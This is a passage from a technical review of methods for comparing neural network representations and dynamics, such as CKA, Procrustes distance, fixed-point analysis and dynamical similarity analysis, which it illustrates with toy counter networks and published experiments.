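Two networks can represent the same things and still have a low soft-matching score. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, consider networks that represent more features than they have units, so each unit mixes several. If one network gives each feature its own unit and the other mixes $n$ features equally in each, matched units correlate at only $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.58 for three features. The researchers trained pairs of small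 networks on 64 known features and found that the two networks in a pair mixed their shared features differently. Comparing features extracted by sparse autoencoders, instead of units, raised the score sharply for networks with 16 or 32 units but lowered it for networks with 8, which had fewer features in common. In large image networks, the same change raised the score in late layers and lowered it in a middle layer of one architecture. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may have built new features instead of recovering existing ones.

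Stricter measures do help distinguish kinds of network. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) grouped 35 image models into families by architecture and training method, then measured how far similarity within a family exceeded similarity between families, in units of the scores' spread. RSA reached 3.95, CKA 3.91 and soft matching 3.59, and all three separated the families more reliably than linear prediction did. However, models from different families may still run the same algorithm.

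### What the scores say about linear readouts

A more direct link to function comes from asking what a later layer could read out. Harvey and colleagues extend their interpretation of CCA, as average agreement between linear readouts, to other measures by changing the penalty on the readout. Let $z$ hold one target number per input, and let $K_X$ and $K_Y$ be the centred Gram matrices, each divided by its trace. If the penalty falls on the size of the readout weights, the best readouts produce $K_Xz$ and $K_Yz$. When the targets are random, with uncorrelated entries of variance 1, the average agreement and the average squared difference are

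$$\mathbb E\,\langle K_Xz, K_Yz\rangle = \operatorname{tr}(K_XK_Y), \qquad \mathbb E\,\|K_Xz - K_Yz\|^2 = \|K_X - K_Y\|^2.$$

Dividing the agreement by the typical sizes of the two readouts gives linear CKA. Penalising the size of the readout's output instead gives CCA.

Procrustes distance does not equal such an average, but it limits one. If $P$ is the distance after scaling both codes to norm 1, then

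$$\frac{P^4}{R} \;\le\; \mathbb E\,\|K_Xz - K_Yz\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{4P^2 - P^4}{R}.$$

$R$ is roughly the number of directions over which the difference $K_X - K_Y$ is spread, and it is at least 2. For the counters, $P^2$ is 0.367 and $R$ is 2.67, so the average squared difference must lie between 0.05 and 0.50, and its actual value is 0.167.

A small Procrustes distance thus guarantees that the readouts are close on average. But when $R$ is large, the readouts can be close on average even if the Procrustes distance is large. Suppose two networks each have 1,000 equally strong directions and share none. $P^2$ then takes its maximum value of 2, but the average squared difference between the readouts is only 0.002. The difference is small only because the readouts themselves are small, with an average squared size of 0.001 each.

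An average can also hide a difference in the one readout that a task needs. For the counters, a task might depend on whether the count is odd, which a linear readout can recover only from the one-hot network. Their cosine of 0.816 might be low enough to raise suspicion, but in larger networks the cosine may be close to 1 despite such a difference. If one network has 1,001 equally strong directions and another has all but one of them, the Procrustes cosine is 0.9995, yet no linear readout of the second network can perform a task that depends on the missing direction.

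Harvey and colleagues show that the worst case is the smallest eigenvalue of $\tfrac12(K_XK_Y + K_YK_X)$, so it is as easy to compute as the average. Because the data are centred, a constant target always gives zero, so we have to exclude it. Even then, the worst case can be too pessimistic, since it may come from a target that no task uses. If the task is known, we can compare the readouts on its targets. For the first ring coordinate, the two counters' readouts are proportional, so their cosine is 1.

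## Networks with similar codes and different computations, and the reverse

So far, most of the networks for which similarity scores were misleading about computation have been small and hand-built. The same problem occurs in large populations of trained recurrent networks, and a complete theory of it exists for one simple class of networks.

### Fixed points in recurrent networks

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained networks on three tasks from neuroscience. In the flip-flop task, a network receives three streams of occasional +1 and −1 pulses and must keep reporting the last pulse in each stream. In the sine-wave task, a constant input sets the frequency of the wave the network must produce. In the integration task, a constant signal selects one of two noisy streams,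 and the network must output the running sum of that stream. They used four architectures (a plain recurrent network and three with gates that control how much of the old state to keep), two nonlinearities, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty. They trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starts, which gave 2,880 networks per task.

On all three tasks, SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture and by nonlinearity, and CKA produced similar groups. Some of the scores had little to do with the task. On the integration task, for example, a trained tanh network was more similar to two untrained networks than to a trained ReLU network.

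The networks looked much more alike when Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared their fixed points. A fixed point is a state $x^*$ that the update rule leaves unchanged while the input $u$ stays constant, so that $F(x^*,u)=x^*$. To find one, researchers start from many states and minimise

$$q(x) = \tfrac12\|F(x,u)-x\|^2,$$

a method that *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) traces to David Sussillo and Omri Barak. In practice they also accept states that move very slowly compared with the task. Close to a fixed point, the network behaves almost linearly:

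$$F(x,u) \approx x^* + J(x-x^*),$$

where $J$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $F$ at $x^*$. If every eigenvalue of $J$ has size below 1, nearby states fall back to the fixed point, which is then stable. If some eigenvalues are larger than 1 and others smaller, the fixed point is a saddle, which attracts states along some directions and repels them along others.

A typical flip-flop network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered signs, arranged like the corners of a cube. Other fixed points, with one, two or three unstable directions, lay between the corners and steered the state towards the right one after a pulse. Three separate one-bit memories would produce the same arrangement. If each has two stable values with an unstable one between them, together they have 27 fixed points: 8 stable corners, 12 points on the edges, 6 on the faces and 1 in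 the centre.

To compare networks automatically, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network 100 times from just beside each fixed point and recorded where it ended up. This gave a graph for each network, with fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as edges. The graphs were very similar across architectures, but the codes were not. Because of this contrast, flip-flop networks later became a test case for dynamical similarity analysis.

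Fixed points are a sensible thing to compare because conjugacy preserves them. If $h$ relabels the states of one network as those of another, then

$$G(h(x^*),u) = h(F(x^*,u)) = h(x^*),$$

so $h(x^*)$ is a fixed point of the second network. A different number of fixed points therefore rules out conjugacy on the whole state space. The same number does not establish it, since the graph says nothing about how the state travels between fixed points or how fast.

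Here too, the result depends on which states are compared. Comparing fixed points would make the two counters look different, even though they are conjugate on the states they reach. During ticks, the ring network has a single fixed point, the origin, while the one-hot network has a line of them, because moving the entries along by one place changes nothing if all four are equal. Neither network visits any of these states while it counts. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) raises a similar concern about trained networks: many never settle into a fixed point, and in others the essential computation happens before they settle.

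The evidence for universality is also weaker than later summaries suggest. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* cites Maheswaranathan and colleagues as showing that networks trained on the same task converge to dynamically equivalent solutions, but their own phrase is "hints of universality". Their comparison of flip-flop graphs required equal numbers of fixed points, so they discarded the networks that deviated from the most common number. These were less than 10% of the population, but they were the networks most likely to have worked differently.

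Results on the other two tasks were more mixed. Sine-wave networks had one fixed point for each input frequency, in the middle of the loop that the state follows. The eigenvalues of $J$ there matched the required frequency well, with small differences between architectures. In the integration task, the fixed points formed an approximate line along which the network stored the running sum. The arrangement of these points grouped by nonlinearity, but not strongly by architecture. The plain networks integrated along a single direction with an eigenvalue of 1, whereas the gated networks spread the integration over many directions.

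The agreement that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found comes partly from the task and partly from the kinds of solutions that standard training tends to produce. A flip-flop network has to keep eight memories distinct for as long as no pulse arrives, and eight stable fixed points are the obvious way to do this, though not the only one. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* trained networks with a penalty for resembling earlier solutions. On a task whose outputs form a cube, one such network had no fixed points that stabilised any of the outputs, and another had an unstable fixed point at every corner. On a task that requires remembering an angle, ordinary networks store it on a ring of fixed points, which the penalty replaced with a line of unstable ones. The unusual networks could outperform ordinary ones when the task was difficult.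 Ordinary training can also produce variety. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal structures among networks trained on the same task with the same loss function.

### One function, many hidden codes

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out exactly how much the hidden code of a two-layer linear network can vary without changing the network's input–output function. Such a network multiplies its input by a matrix $W_1$ to get the hidden state, then multiplies the hidden state by $W_2$ to get the output, so its function depends only on the product $W_2W_1$. As before, the next layer can undo any invertible change of code. If $Q$ is an invertible matrix, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the product the same.

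Suppose the input is the one-hot vector for a count and the output is the matching ring state. The network then has to compute

$$W_2W_1 = C = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&-1&0\\ 0&1&0&-1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With four hidden units, we can set $W_1 = Q$ and $W_2 = CQ^{-1}$ for any invertible $Q$. The hidden states for the four counts are then the columns of $Q$, so any four linearly independent vectors can serve as the code. Another solution computes the ring state in the first layer, keeps two hidden units at zero and copies the other two to the output. No invertible $Q$ turns the one-hot code into this one, because this code discards the difference between odd and even counts, which isn't needed for the output. Braun and colleagues derive a formula for every solution, including those that discard irrelevant parts of the input.

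Two networks can also have the same hidden code and compute different functions. If we keep $W_1$ as the identity and replace the readout $C$ with the row $(1,-1,1,-1)$, the network's output indicates whether the count is even or odd. The hidden code does not change, so every similarity measure gives the two networks a perfect score.

Requiring a network to generalise well or to be robust to input noise does not reduce this freedom. The error on new inputs also depends only on $W_2W_1$. Noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every input unit adds $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\|W_2W_1\|^2$ to the expected loss, and this term is the same for every hidden code.

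Noise in the weights is different. If $\Xi_1$ and $\Xi_2$ are random errors in the two layers, the product changes by

$$(W_2+\Xi_2)(W_1+\Xi_1) - W_2W_1 = W_2\Xi_1 + \Xi_2W_1 + \Xi_2\Xi_1.$$

Large readout weights amplify errors in the first layer, and large hidden activations amplify errors in the readout. With $H$ for the matrix of hidden states, $P$ for the number of inputs and suitably scaled noise, Braun and colleagues show that the expected loss is

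$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\|H\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2 + c\right),$$

where $c$ does not depend on the code. In the example, the inputs form an identity matrix, so $H = W_1$ and the costs are easy to compute:

| Hidden code | $\lVert H\rVert^2$ | $\lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, ten times larger | 400 | 0.04 | 400.04 |
| One-hot | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Ring | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Ring, scaled by 0.84 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 5.66 |

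The last row is the minimum, and only rotations and reflections of this code achieve it. In general, if the inputs are linearly independent and the columns of $Y$ are the target outputs, the most robust networks all satisfy

$$H^\top H = (Y^\top Y)^{1/2}.$$

The right-hand side contains only the targets. Braun and colleagues call such codes task-specific, and the Procrustes distance between any two of them for the same task is zero. A match between two task-specific codes is evidence about function, because squaring $H^\top H$ gives the dot products between the targets. These dot products determine the outputs only up to a rotation or reflection. For example, a network that outputs the ring states clockwise has the same dot products, and so the same hidden geometry, as one that outputs them anticlockwise.

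The theorem describes the exact optimum, and a network can be fairly robust without reaching it. The one-hot code is only about 41% worse than the best code in the table, so a network under weak pressure to be robust might keep using it.

Braun and colleagues also simulated networks whose weights changed at random while still solving a task. When nothing favored small weights or activations, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, even between networks that computed the same function. Among task-specific networks, the scores stayed constant. Linear regression scores were slightly higher for networks with the same function, but they depended more on the kind of solution. Codes that carried irrelevant input directions predicted other codes well because they contained more information.

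Nonlinear networks have similar freedom, although no comparable formula describes all of it. Braun and colleagues took a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits and changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image. They also expanded trained networks in ways that exactly preserve the function, for example by rescaling units or adding units that the readout ignores. Noise in the weights raised the test error faster in the expanded networks than in the originals, as the linear theory would suggest.

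Common training methods penalise large weights, which makes a linear network's code unique up to rotation. But Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained every network in their study with such a penalty, and the networks' codes still differed by architecture. The uniqueness result therefore does not extend to nonlinear recurrent networks with different architectures.

### Easy and hard features

How much of a trained network's activity encodes a feature can depend on how easy the feature is to compute. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer feed-forward network to report two features of 32 binary inputs, each through a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly,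 including on new inputs.

They then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer's activity each feature explained. *Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard feature only about 5%. The network used both features. Pushing the hidden state along one feature's direction could reverse the network's answer about that feature on every input without affecting its answer about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller push, as expected for a direction with less variance.

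Such an imbalance can strongly affect CKA. If the two-feature network has no other activity and its easy direction has ten times the variance of its hard one, its CKA with a network that represents only the easy feature is $10/\sqrt{101} = 0.995$. Its CKA with a network that represents only the hard feature is $1/\sqrt{101} = 0.100$. The corresponding Procrustes cosines are 0.953 and 0.302. The two-feature network shares exactly one of its two functions with each of the other networks, yet one comparison suggests near identity and the other almost no relation.

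RSA comparisons of trained networks gave the same impression. In *Representation biases*, a network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar even to each other. In the earlier experiments, two networks that each computed a pair of hard features could be less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features.

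The imbalance has at least two causes. One is that networks learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to get more variance. Training on the hard feature before the easy one only narrowed the gap. The other is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, it can compute XOR as "at least one input is on, but not both" or as "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate quantities, which a regression on the final answer alone does not capture. When Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. Some of the low similarity between networks with the same hard task may therefore reflect differences in method.

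For transformers, the order in which features were reported also mattered. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to read strings of letters and report several features one after another. Just before the output, simpler features generally explained more variance, and so did features reported earlier. On strings of nested brackets, the maximum nesting depth explained the most variance in the last layer of the encoder, which reads the input. In the last layer of the decoder, which produces the answers, the most variance was explained by the simplest feature, which depends on a single bracket. Two transformers could therefore look alike in the encoder layer because of nesting depth and in the decoder layer because of a single bracket.

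The preference for easy features has exceptions. In one experiment, shape accounted for more variance than colour in the representations of image networks with residual connections, although the networks learned colour faster. Feed-forward networks trained with moderate dropout (randomly silencing units) and the Adam optimiser slightly favoured the hard feature. We therefore cannot correct for the bias by assuming that it always favours easy features.

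In the two-feature example, CCA, which ignores variance, gives a perfect score against both of the single-feature networks. But *Representation biases* points out that all but two dimensions of the trained layer are irrelevant to the output, so a measure that treats all dimensions equally would mostly compare noise. The paper also considers the objection that a difference in variance is a real property of the network and not a bias, since it affects how large a perturbation must be to change the output. It replies that the difference still leads researchers to overlook part of the computation. Interventions help, but researchers usually choose their targets using the same variance-based tools, so they can confirm that the easy feature matters without ever finding the hard one.

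### Computing on encrypted states

*Representation biases* uses homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of the separation between code and computation. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step turns one encrypted state into another, and decrypting the new state gives exactly what the original calculation would have produced. The computation is therefore systematic throughout, even though the scheme is designed to make its states look meaningless to anyone without the key.

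Decryption therefore satisfies the update equation for a one-way relation, but it has no inverse because secure schemes can encrypt the same value in many ways.

A masked counter shows the effect on similarity scores. At the start of each run, it draws a random number $r$ from 0 to 3. Four of its units store $r$ as a one-hot vector, and another four store the count plus $r$, modulo 4, in the same way. Each tick moves the second vector along by one place, and the decoder subtracts $r$ to report the count. This subtraction maps every state of the network to a state of the ordinary one-hot counter and satisfies all three equations for a one-way relation. But if we stack four ticks from runs with each value of $r$, no unit in the masked counter is correlated with any unit in the ordinary one, so linear CKA, the Procrustes cosine and every canonical correlation between the two counters are exactly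 0.

A nonlinear map would find the relation, but allowing arbitrary maps brings back the opposite error, because the map can then perform the computation itself. Any measure therefore has to restrict its maps. Homomorphic encryption shows that the map relating two networks can in principle be too complex for any measure restricted to simple maps, so a low score alone can never prove that two networks compute differently.

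Lampinen and colleagues are arguing about what is possible, and do not suggest that trained networks encrypt their states. They note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which may help explain why real networks tend towards simpler codes. What is efficient to compute, what the task demands and what gradient descent finds easily may all push different systems towards similar codes. The weight noise that Braun and colleagues analysed is one such pressure. A less encouraging explanation for the observed similarity is that all systems learn the easiest features, and these dominate every comparison.

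### Two meanings of functional similarity

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity implies functional similarity. This is consistent with Braun and colleagues' finding that networks with identical codes can compute different functions, because "function" has a different meaning in each result.

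Almudévar and Ortega call two hidden codes $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ functionally similar for a task $Y$ if neither contains information about $Y$ that the other lacks:

$$I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1) = I(Z_1;Y\mid Z_2) = 0.$$

They call the codes representationally similar if the same holds with the input in place of $Y$. Since the correct answer to a task is a function of the input, two codes with the same information about the input also have the same information about the answer. This definition uses ideal readouts that extract everything a code contains, rather than the readouts the networks actually have.

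A more practical version limits how complicated the maps between codes may be, for example to linear maps. It keeps the second network's readout $r_2$ and fits a map $s$, called a stitcher, that feeds the first network's states into it. If an allowed map $\psi$ turns $Z_1$ exactly into $Z_2$, then

$$r_2(\psi(z_1)) = r_2(z_2)$$

for every input, so the stitched network performs as well as the second network. The same argument with the inverse of $\psi$ covers the other direction. Neither direction compares the first network's own outputs with those of the second. Each replaces one network's readout with a fitted map followed by the other's readout.

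For Braun and colleagues, by contrast, the function is $W_2W_1$, which includes each network's own readout. They are right that the two networks above that share a one-hot code compute different functions, since one outputs the ring state and the other reports whether the count is even. Almudévar and Ortega's theorem also correctly implies that either code supports both tasks, but it concerns only what someone could read from a hidden state. A claim about an algorithm must also account for what the network does with that state.

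According to both papers, networks can be functionally similar without having similar codes. One of the solutions above computes the ring state from a one-hot hidden code, and another computes it from a ring code. Linear regression from the ring code explains only two thirds of the variance in the one-hot code. The one-hot network's readout still recovers ring states exactly after the map $s(z) = \tfrac12 C^\top z$, because $C\cdot\tfrac12C^\top$ is the identity. For telling odd counts from even ones, the two codes are not functionally similar under linear maps, but they are if the maps can include squared terms.

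Almudévar and Ortega tested the relation on 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. They scored each pair by how well an allowed map could reconstruct each code from the other, using the worse of the two directions. As this score approached 1, so did the chance that a stitched network reached at least 95% of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low scores also reached 95%. When the maps were limited to rotations and uniform scaling, CKA and RSA followed the reconstruction score closely in fully connected networks ($R^2$ of 0.94 and 0.91).

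These experiments give only limited reassurance about scores just below 1. They compare overall accuracy, so two networks could match while making mistakes on different images. The proof requires an exact map between the codes, and a good approximate map can miss a feature that matters. If the easy feature has ten times the variance of the hard one, as in the earlier example, a network that represents only the easy feature reconstructs 91% of the variance in the two-feature code but contains no information about the hard feature. Almudévar and Ortega also did not test transformers or compare networks across architecture types.

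In a recurrent network, an exact match implies more than their theorem does. Suppose an invertible linear map $h$ takes the complete hidden state $x_t$ of one recurrent network to the state $y_t$ of another at every step of every tested sequence. Then

$$h(F(x_t,u)) = h(x_{t+1}) = y_{t+1} = G(y_t,u) = G(h(x_t),u),$$

so the update rules match on all the states that the test visited, and only the readouts can still differ. The argument fails for a transformer if we follow a single layer, because the next hidden state there also depends on earlier tokens. It fails for recurrent networks too if the match is only approximate, since the error may contain a faint direction on which the update depends. Nor does it survive averaging over trials, because an average of several states need not be a state from which the network ever computes the next one: three decision networks can have matching average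 trajectories and still follow different dynamics.

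## Dynamical similarity analysis

*Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) to compare the update rules of two networks. DSA fits a linear update rule to each network's recorded activity, then measures how much the two rules still differ after the rotation or reflection that best aligns them. It needs only recordings, so it also suits brains, which researchers cannot start from chosen states to look for fixed points.

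### Turning nonlinear dynamics into a matrix

Most recurrent networks have nonlinear updates, which no matrix acting on the hidden state can reproduce exactly. In 1931 Bernard Koopman showed that the dynamics become linear if one follows functions of the state instead of the state itself. The Koopman operator takes a function $u$ of the state and returns the function that gives the value of $u$ one step later. For an update rule $f$ without inputs, Godara and colleagues write

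$$(\mathcal K_f u)(x) = u(f(x)).$$

This operator is linear even if $f$ is not, because advancing the sum of two functions gives the sum of the advanced functions. For example, if a system squares a positive number $x$ at every step, the update is nonlinear in $x$ but linear in $\log x$, which doubles at each step.

Most systems need infinitely many functions, but the ring counter visits only four states $(a,b)$, so four are enough: the constant 1, $a$, $b$ and $a^2-b^2$. A tick turns $a$ into $-b$ and $b$ into $a$, and flips the sign of $a^2-b^2$. On these functions, the Koopman operator is a matrix with eigenvalues 1, $i$, $-i$ and $-1$. The size of an eigenvalue gives the growth or decay per step and its angle gives the rotation, so $\pm i$ correspond to the quarter turn and $-1$ to the alternation between even and odd counts. Conjugate systems always have the same Koopman eigenvalues,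 and the one-hot counter also has these four on its four states.

Dynamic mode decomposition approximates the operator from data. A researcher chooses finitely many functions, records their values over time and fits a matrix that maps each set of values to the next. Choosing the functions is the hard part, and DSA avoids it by using delay embedding, which joins each recorded state with earlier states into one long vector.

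Suppose we record only the first ring unit, which runs through 1, 0, −1, 0. A value of 0 could mean count 1 or count 3, but the previous value distinguishes them. The pairs of current and previous values for counts 0 to 3 are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, which together form the complete ring code. A theorem by Floris Takens shows that enough delayed values can reconstruct a whole system from a partial recording.

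### From recordings to a distance

DSA starts from recordings of both networks at regular time steps. The recordings may differ in the number of units, trials and time steps, because the method never pairs a state of one network with a state of the other. For each network, it stacks $p$ successive states into

$$h_t = (x_t, x_{t-1}, \dots, x_{t-p+1}).$$

These vectors form the rows of a large matrix $H$ with singular value decomposition $H = V\Sigma U^\top$. The first $r$ columns of $V$ supply $r$ coordinates $v_t$ for every time point, and least squares then gives the $r \times r$ matrix $A$ for which $v_{t+1} \approx Av_t$ holds best. The distance between two networks with matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$ is

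$$d(A_1,A_2) = \min_{C^\top C = I}\|A_1 - CA_2C^{-1}\|.$$

In ordinary Procrustes distance the rotation acts on one side only, because it acts on states. An update rule takes a state as input and returns a state, so a change of coordinates affects it twice. If $y_t = Cx_t$ and $x_{t+1} = Ax_t$, then

$$y_{t+1} = Cx_{t+1} = CAx_t = CAC^{-1}y_t.$$

Multiplying by $C$ on the left alone would change the direction of movement at each state without changing the state itself, which can completely alter the dynamics. For example, if $C = A_{\text{ring}}^{-1}$, then $CA_{\text{ring}}$ is the identity, the update rule of a network whose state never changes. One-sided alignment would therefore rate a working counter as identical to a network that stays in its initial state.

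The coordinates from $V$ are already whitened, which matters because rotations cannot undo stretching. If we stretch the first ring unit tenfold, the ring network's update matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&-10\\ 0.1&0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its distance from the original matrix is 9.0, although the network counts as before. After whitening the distance is 0. In general, as long as $r$ is large enough to keep every direction, an invertible linear map of a network's states changes its fitted matrix only by a rotation or reflection.

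No formula gives the best $C$, so Ostrow and colleagues search for it by gradient descent. They write $C = (I-S)(I+S)^{-1}$ with $S^\top = -S$, which guarantees that $C$ is orthogonal, and the distance usually settles within about 200 steps. The search can get stuck, which makes the reported distance too large. This parameterization produces only rotations, not reflections. A search limited to it would give a distance of 2.83 between the ring counter and its clockwise twin, although a reflection reduces the distance to 0.

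Like the shape metrics, the distance satisfies the triangle inequality. An angular version runs from 0 to $\pi$ and ignores the overall size of the matrices. Ostrow and colleagues note that $C$ can be any invertible matrix if only conjugacy matters, though the distance is then no longer a proper metric. Godara and colleagues dispute that either choice of $C$ tests conjugacy. DSA has no separate term for a network's inputs, but the later InputDSA does. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) applies InputDSA to networks with fixed recurrent weights.

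### The distance between the two counters

For the counters we can skip the fitting and use the update matrices directly. The ring matrix has eigenvalues $i$ and $-i$. The centred one-hot states occupy three directions, in which the update has eigenvalues $i$, $-i$ and $-1$. If we add a row and a column of zeros to the ring matrix and rotate the one-hot matrix so that their quarter turns line up, the two become

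$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&-1&0\\ 1&0&0\\ 0&0&0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0&-1&0\\ 1&0&0\\ 0&0&-1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two matrices differ in one entry, so the distance is 1, and no other $C$ makes it smaller. For matrices like these, whose eigenvectors are perpendicular, DSA pairs the two networks' eigenvalues as closely as possible and adds up the squared differences. Here, every eigenvalue except the $-1$ has an exact match.

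Both networks count modulo 4 and are conjugate on the states they reach, so a positive distance between them is a false negative for conjugacy. Their Koopman operators agree, but the ring network's eigenvalue $-1$ belongs to the eigenfunction $a^2-b^2$, which is not a linear function of the recorded state. Adding delays does not supply this function, because each earlier ring state is a linear function of the current one, but adding squares of the coordinates would.

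A distance of 1 is large here. A ring network that counts modulo 5 turns by 72 degrees per tick instead of 90, and its distance from the modulo-4 ring is only 0.44. DSA thus ranks a network that computes a different function as closer than a conjugate one.

### The original tests

Ostrow and colleagues first tested DSA on networks that seemed to share their dynamics but not their geometry. They trained 240 networks of 50 units on a three-stream flip-flop task, varying the architecture, nonlinearity, learning rate and random seed. They ran every network on the same 64 input sequences and reduced its activity to ten principal components. With 75 delays of these components, each time point had 750 numbers, which they reduced to rank 100.

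Procrustes distances grouped the networks by architecture and by nonlinearity, and a linear classifier could recover both labels from them. DSA distances were close to zero and did not separate the networks into these groups, and the classifier did little better than chance. Ostrow and colleagues call this result correct because Maheswaranathan and colleagues had found that fixed points agreed across networks, though only approximately. A measure that gave every pair of networks a small distance would also pass this test, so it is just as important to test whether DSA gives large distances when the dynamics differ.

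For that case they used three types of decision network from Galgali, Sahani and Mante (2023), in *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation*. Each accumulates evidence for one of two choices. The first type has two stable states, the second a line of stable states, and the third a single stable state to which it keeps leaking back. An extra input forces the second and third types to follow the first on average. If $x_t$ is the state on one trial, $\bar x_t$ its average over trials, $\bar y_t$ the average for the first type and $\alpha$ the length of a time step, their update is

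$$x_{t+1} = \bar y_{t+1} + (I + \alpha A)(x_t - \bar x_t)$$

plus noise. The last bracket averages to zero, so the average trajectories match exactly. A network's own matrix $A$ affects only how single trials stray from the average. On the line of stable states a deviation persists, whereas in the slower direction of the leaky network it shrinks by 0.5% per step. That is hard to see in one step, but over 100 steps it adds up to 39%.

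With 100 delays and rank 50, DSA separated the three types almost perfectly, and Procrustes did not. The comparison was uneven, however, because DSA received the noisy single trials, while Procrustes received only the averages, which the extra input had made identical. The result shows that single trials contain information about the type that the averages lack, but a geometric measure of how trials scatter around their average might also have separated the types.

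The next two tests used a simulated ring attractor, a network of 100 to 300 neurons in which a bump of activity can sit anywhere on a ring. Neuroscientists use such networks to model how the brain tracks the direction of the head. In one test, Ostrow and colleagues passed the recorded activity $s$ of each neuron through

$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta s}}$$

and raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 4. This narrows the bump and bends the ring out of its plane, but it is invertible and leaves the simulated dynamics as they were. Procrustes distance from the least deformed ring grew with $\beta$, while the angular DSA distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. These networks are conjugate, so the exact answer is 0, and Ostrow and colleagues suggest that errors in the fit or the search account for the rest.

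The other test cut the ring into a curved line by removing neurons from one end until the remaining ends no longer connected. DSA distance from the fully cut network stayed near 0 for most partly cut networks and jumped to almost $\pi/2$ for the intact ring. The jump began slightly before the ring was intact, when about a tenth of the neurons needed for a complete cut were still missing, although such a network is by definition a line. DSA may barely detect a small gap that noisy activity can cross, because it fits recorded trajectories.

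Ostrow and colleagues also tested DSA with parts removed, comparing a plain and a gated network that both produced sine waves. The full method rated the two networks as highly similar, but Procrustes on the stacked vectors and DSA without delays did not.

In their last application, Ostrow and colleagues compared how networks change during training. They recorded statistics of weights and activations during training and treated them as trajectories. A linear classifier using the DSA distances identified, with 88.5% accuracy, which of four learning rules had produced a set of trajectories. An earlier study had reached about 55% with a linear classifier on the same data, but Ostrow and colleagues had an easier task because they pooled several trajectories into each item.

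### Choosing delays and rank

CKA and Procrustes distance have no settings of this kind. DSA has at least two, and Ostrow and colleagues chose different values for almost every experiment:

| Experiment | Delays | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop networks | 75 | 100 |
| Decision networks | 100 | 50 |
| Deformed ring attractor | 10 | 1,000 |
| Cut ring attractor | 10 | 100 |
| Statistics of image networks during training | 4 | 45 |
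| Three-layer networks during training | 100 | 500 |

The recommended number of delays and rank are those for which $A$ predicts the next step well. In a sweep over ten flip-flop networks, predictions improved with more delays and higher rank and then levelled off, so many combinations predicted about equally well. The distance can depend on which of these combinations a researcher picks. For example, suppose we shrink the one-hot counter's odd–even direction slightly, so that it carries the least variance. At rank 2 the decomposition drops this direction, and the distance to the ring counter is 0. At rank 3 it keeps the direction, whitening restores its full weight, and the distance is 1.

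The scale of the distance also depends on the size of $A$, so values of 0.3 at rank 50 and at rank 500 are not comparable. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* therefore compares each distance with distances to the same activity after shuffling its time points. It uses at most 20 delays and never more than half the length of a run. Short runs allow few delays. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) applies DSA to models of cognition whose trials last only six frames, so a stacked vector can cover only a few frames.

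### Many ways to add modulo 3

*Phase Codes Emerge in Recurrent Neural Networks Optimized for Modular Arithmetic* (2025) uses DSA to map the solutions networks learn for a task similar to the counters'. A network receives three brief pulses, each standing for 0, 1 or 2, and must report whether their sum is divisible by 3. The 90 trained networks have 100 units each and span two nonlinearities, three time constants, three noise levels and five random seeds.

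Some networks learned a phase code. Their state circles continuously, even without input, and each pulse pushes it forwards or backwards by an amount that depends on the number and hardly on when the pulse arrives. The shifts add up, and at the end of a trial the position on the circle falls into one of three clusters, one for each remainder.

Other networks solved the task differently. One moved clockwise between fixed points arranged in a hexagon, and another moved across a grid of fixed points. A third oscillated quickly and ended in nine clusters instead of three. A fourth stepped along a line of fixed points. Since the sum of three such numbers never exceeds 6, a network like the fourth could in principle store the plain sum, and the readout could compute the remainder. Many people would call that a different algorithm from going round a circle.

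On a two-dimensional map of the DSA distances, the phase-code network that the study examined most closely lies in a region of its own. The map is useful for choosing which networks to inspect. But the study identified the mechanisms by inspecting individual networks, and it did not measure how often networks that are close together on the map share a mechanism.

### Learning a task from its parts

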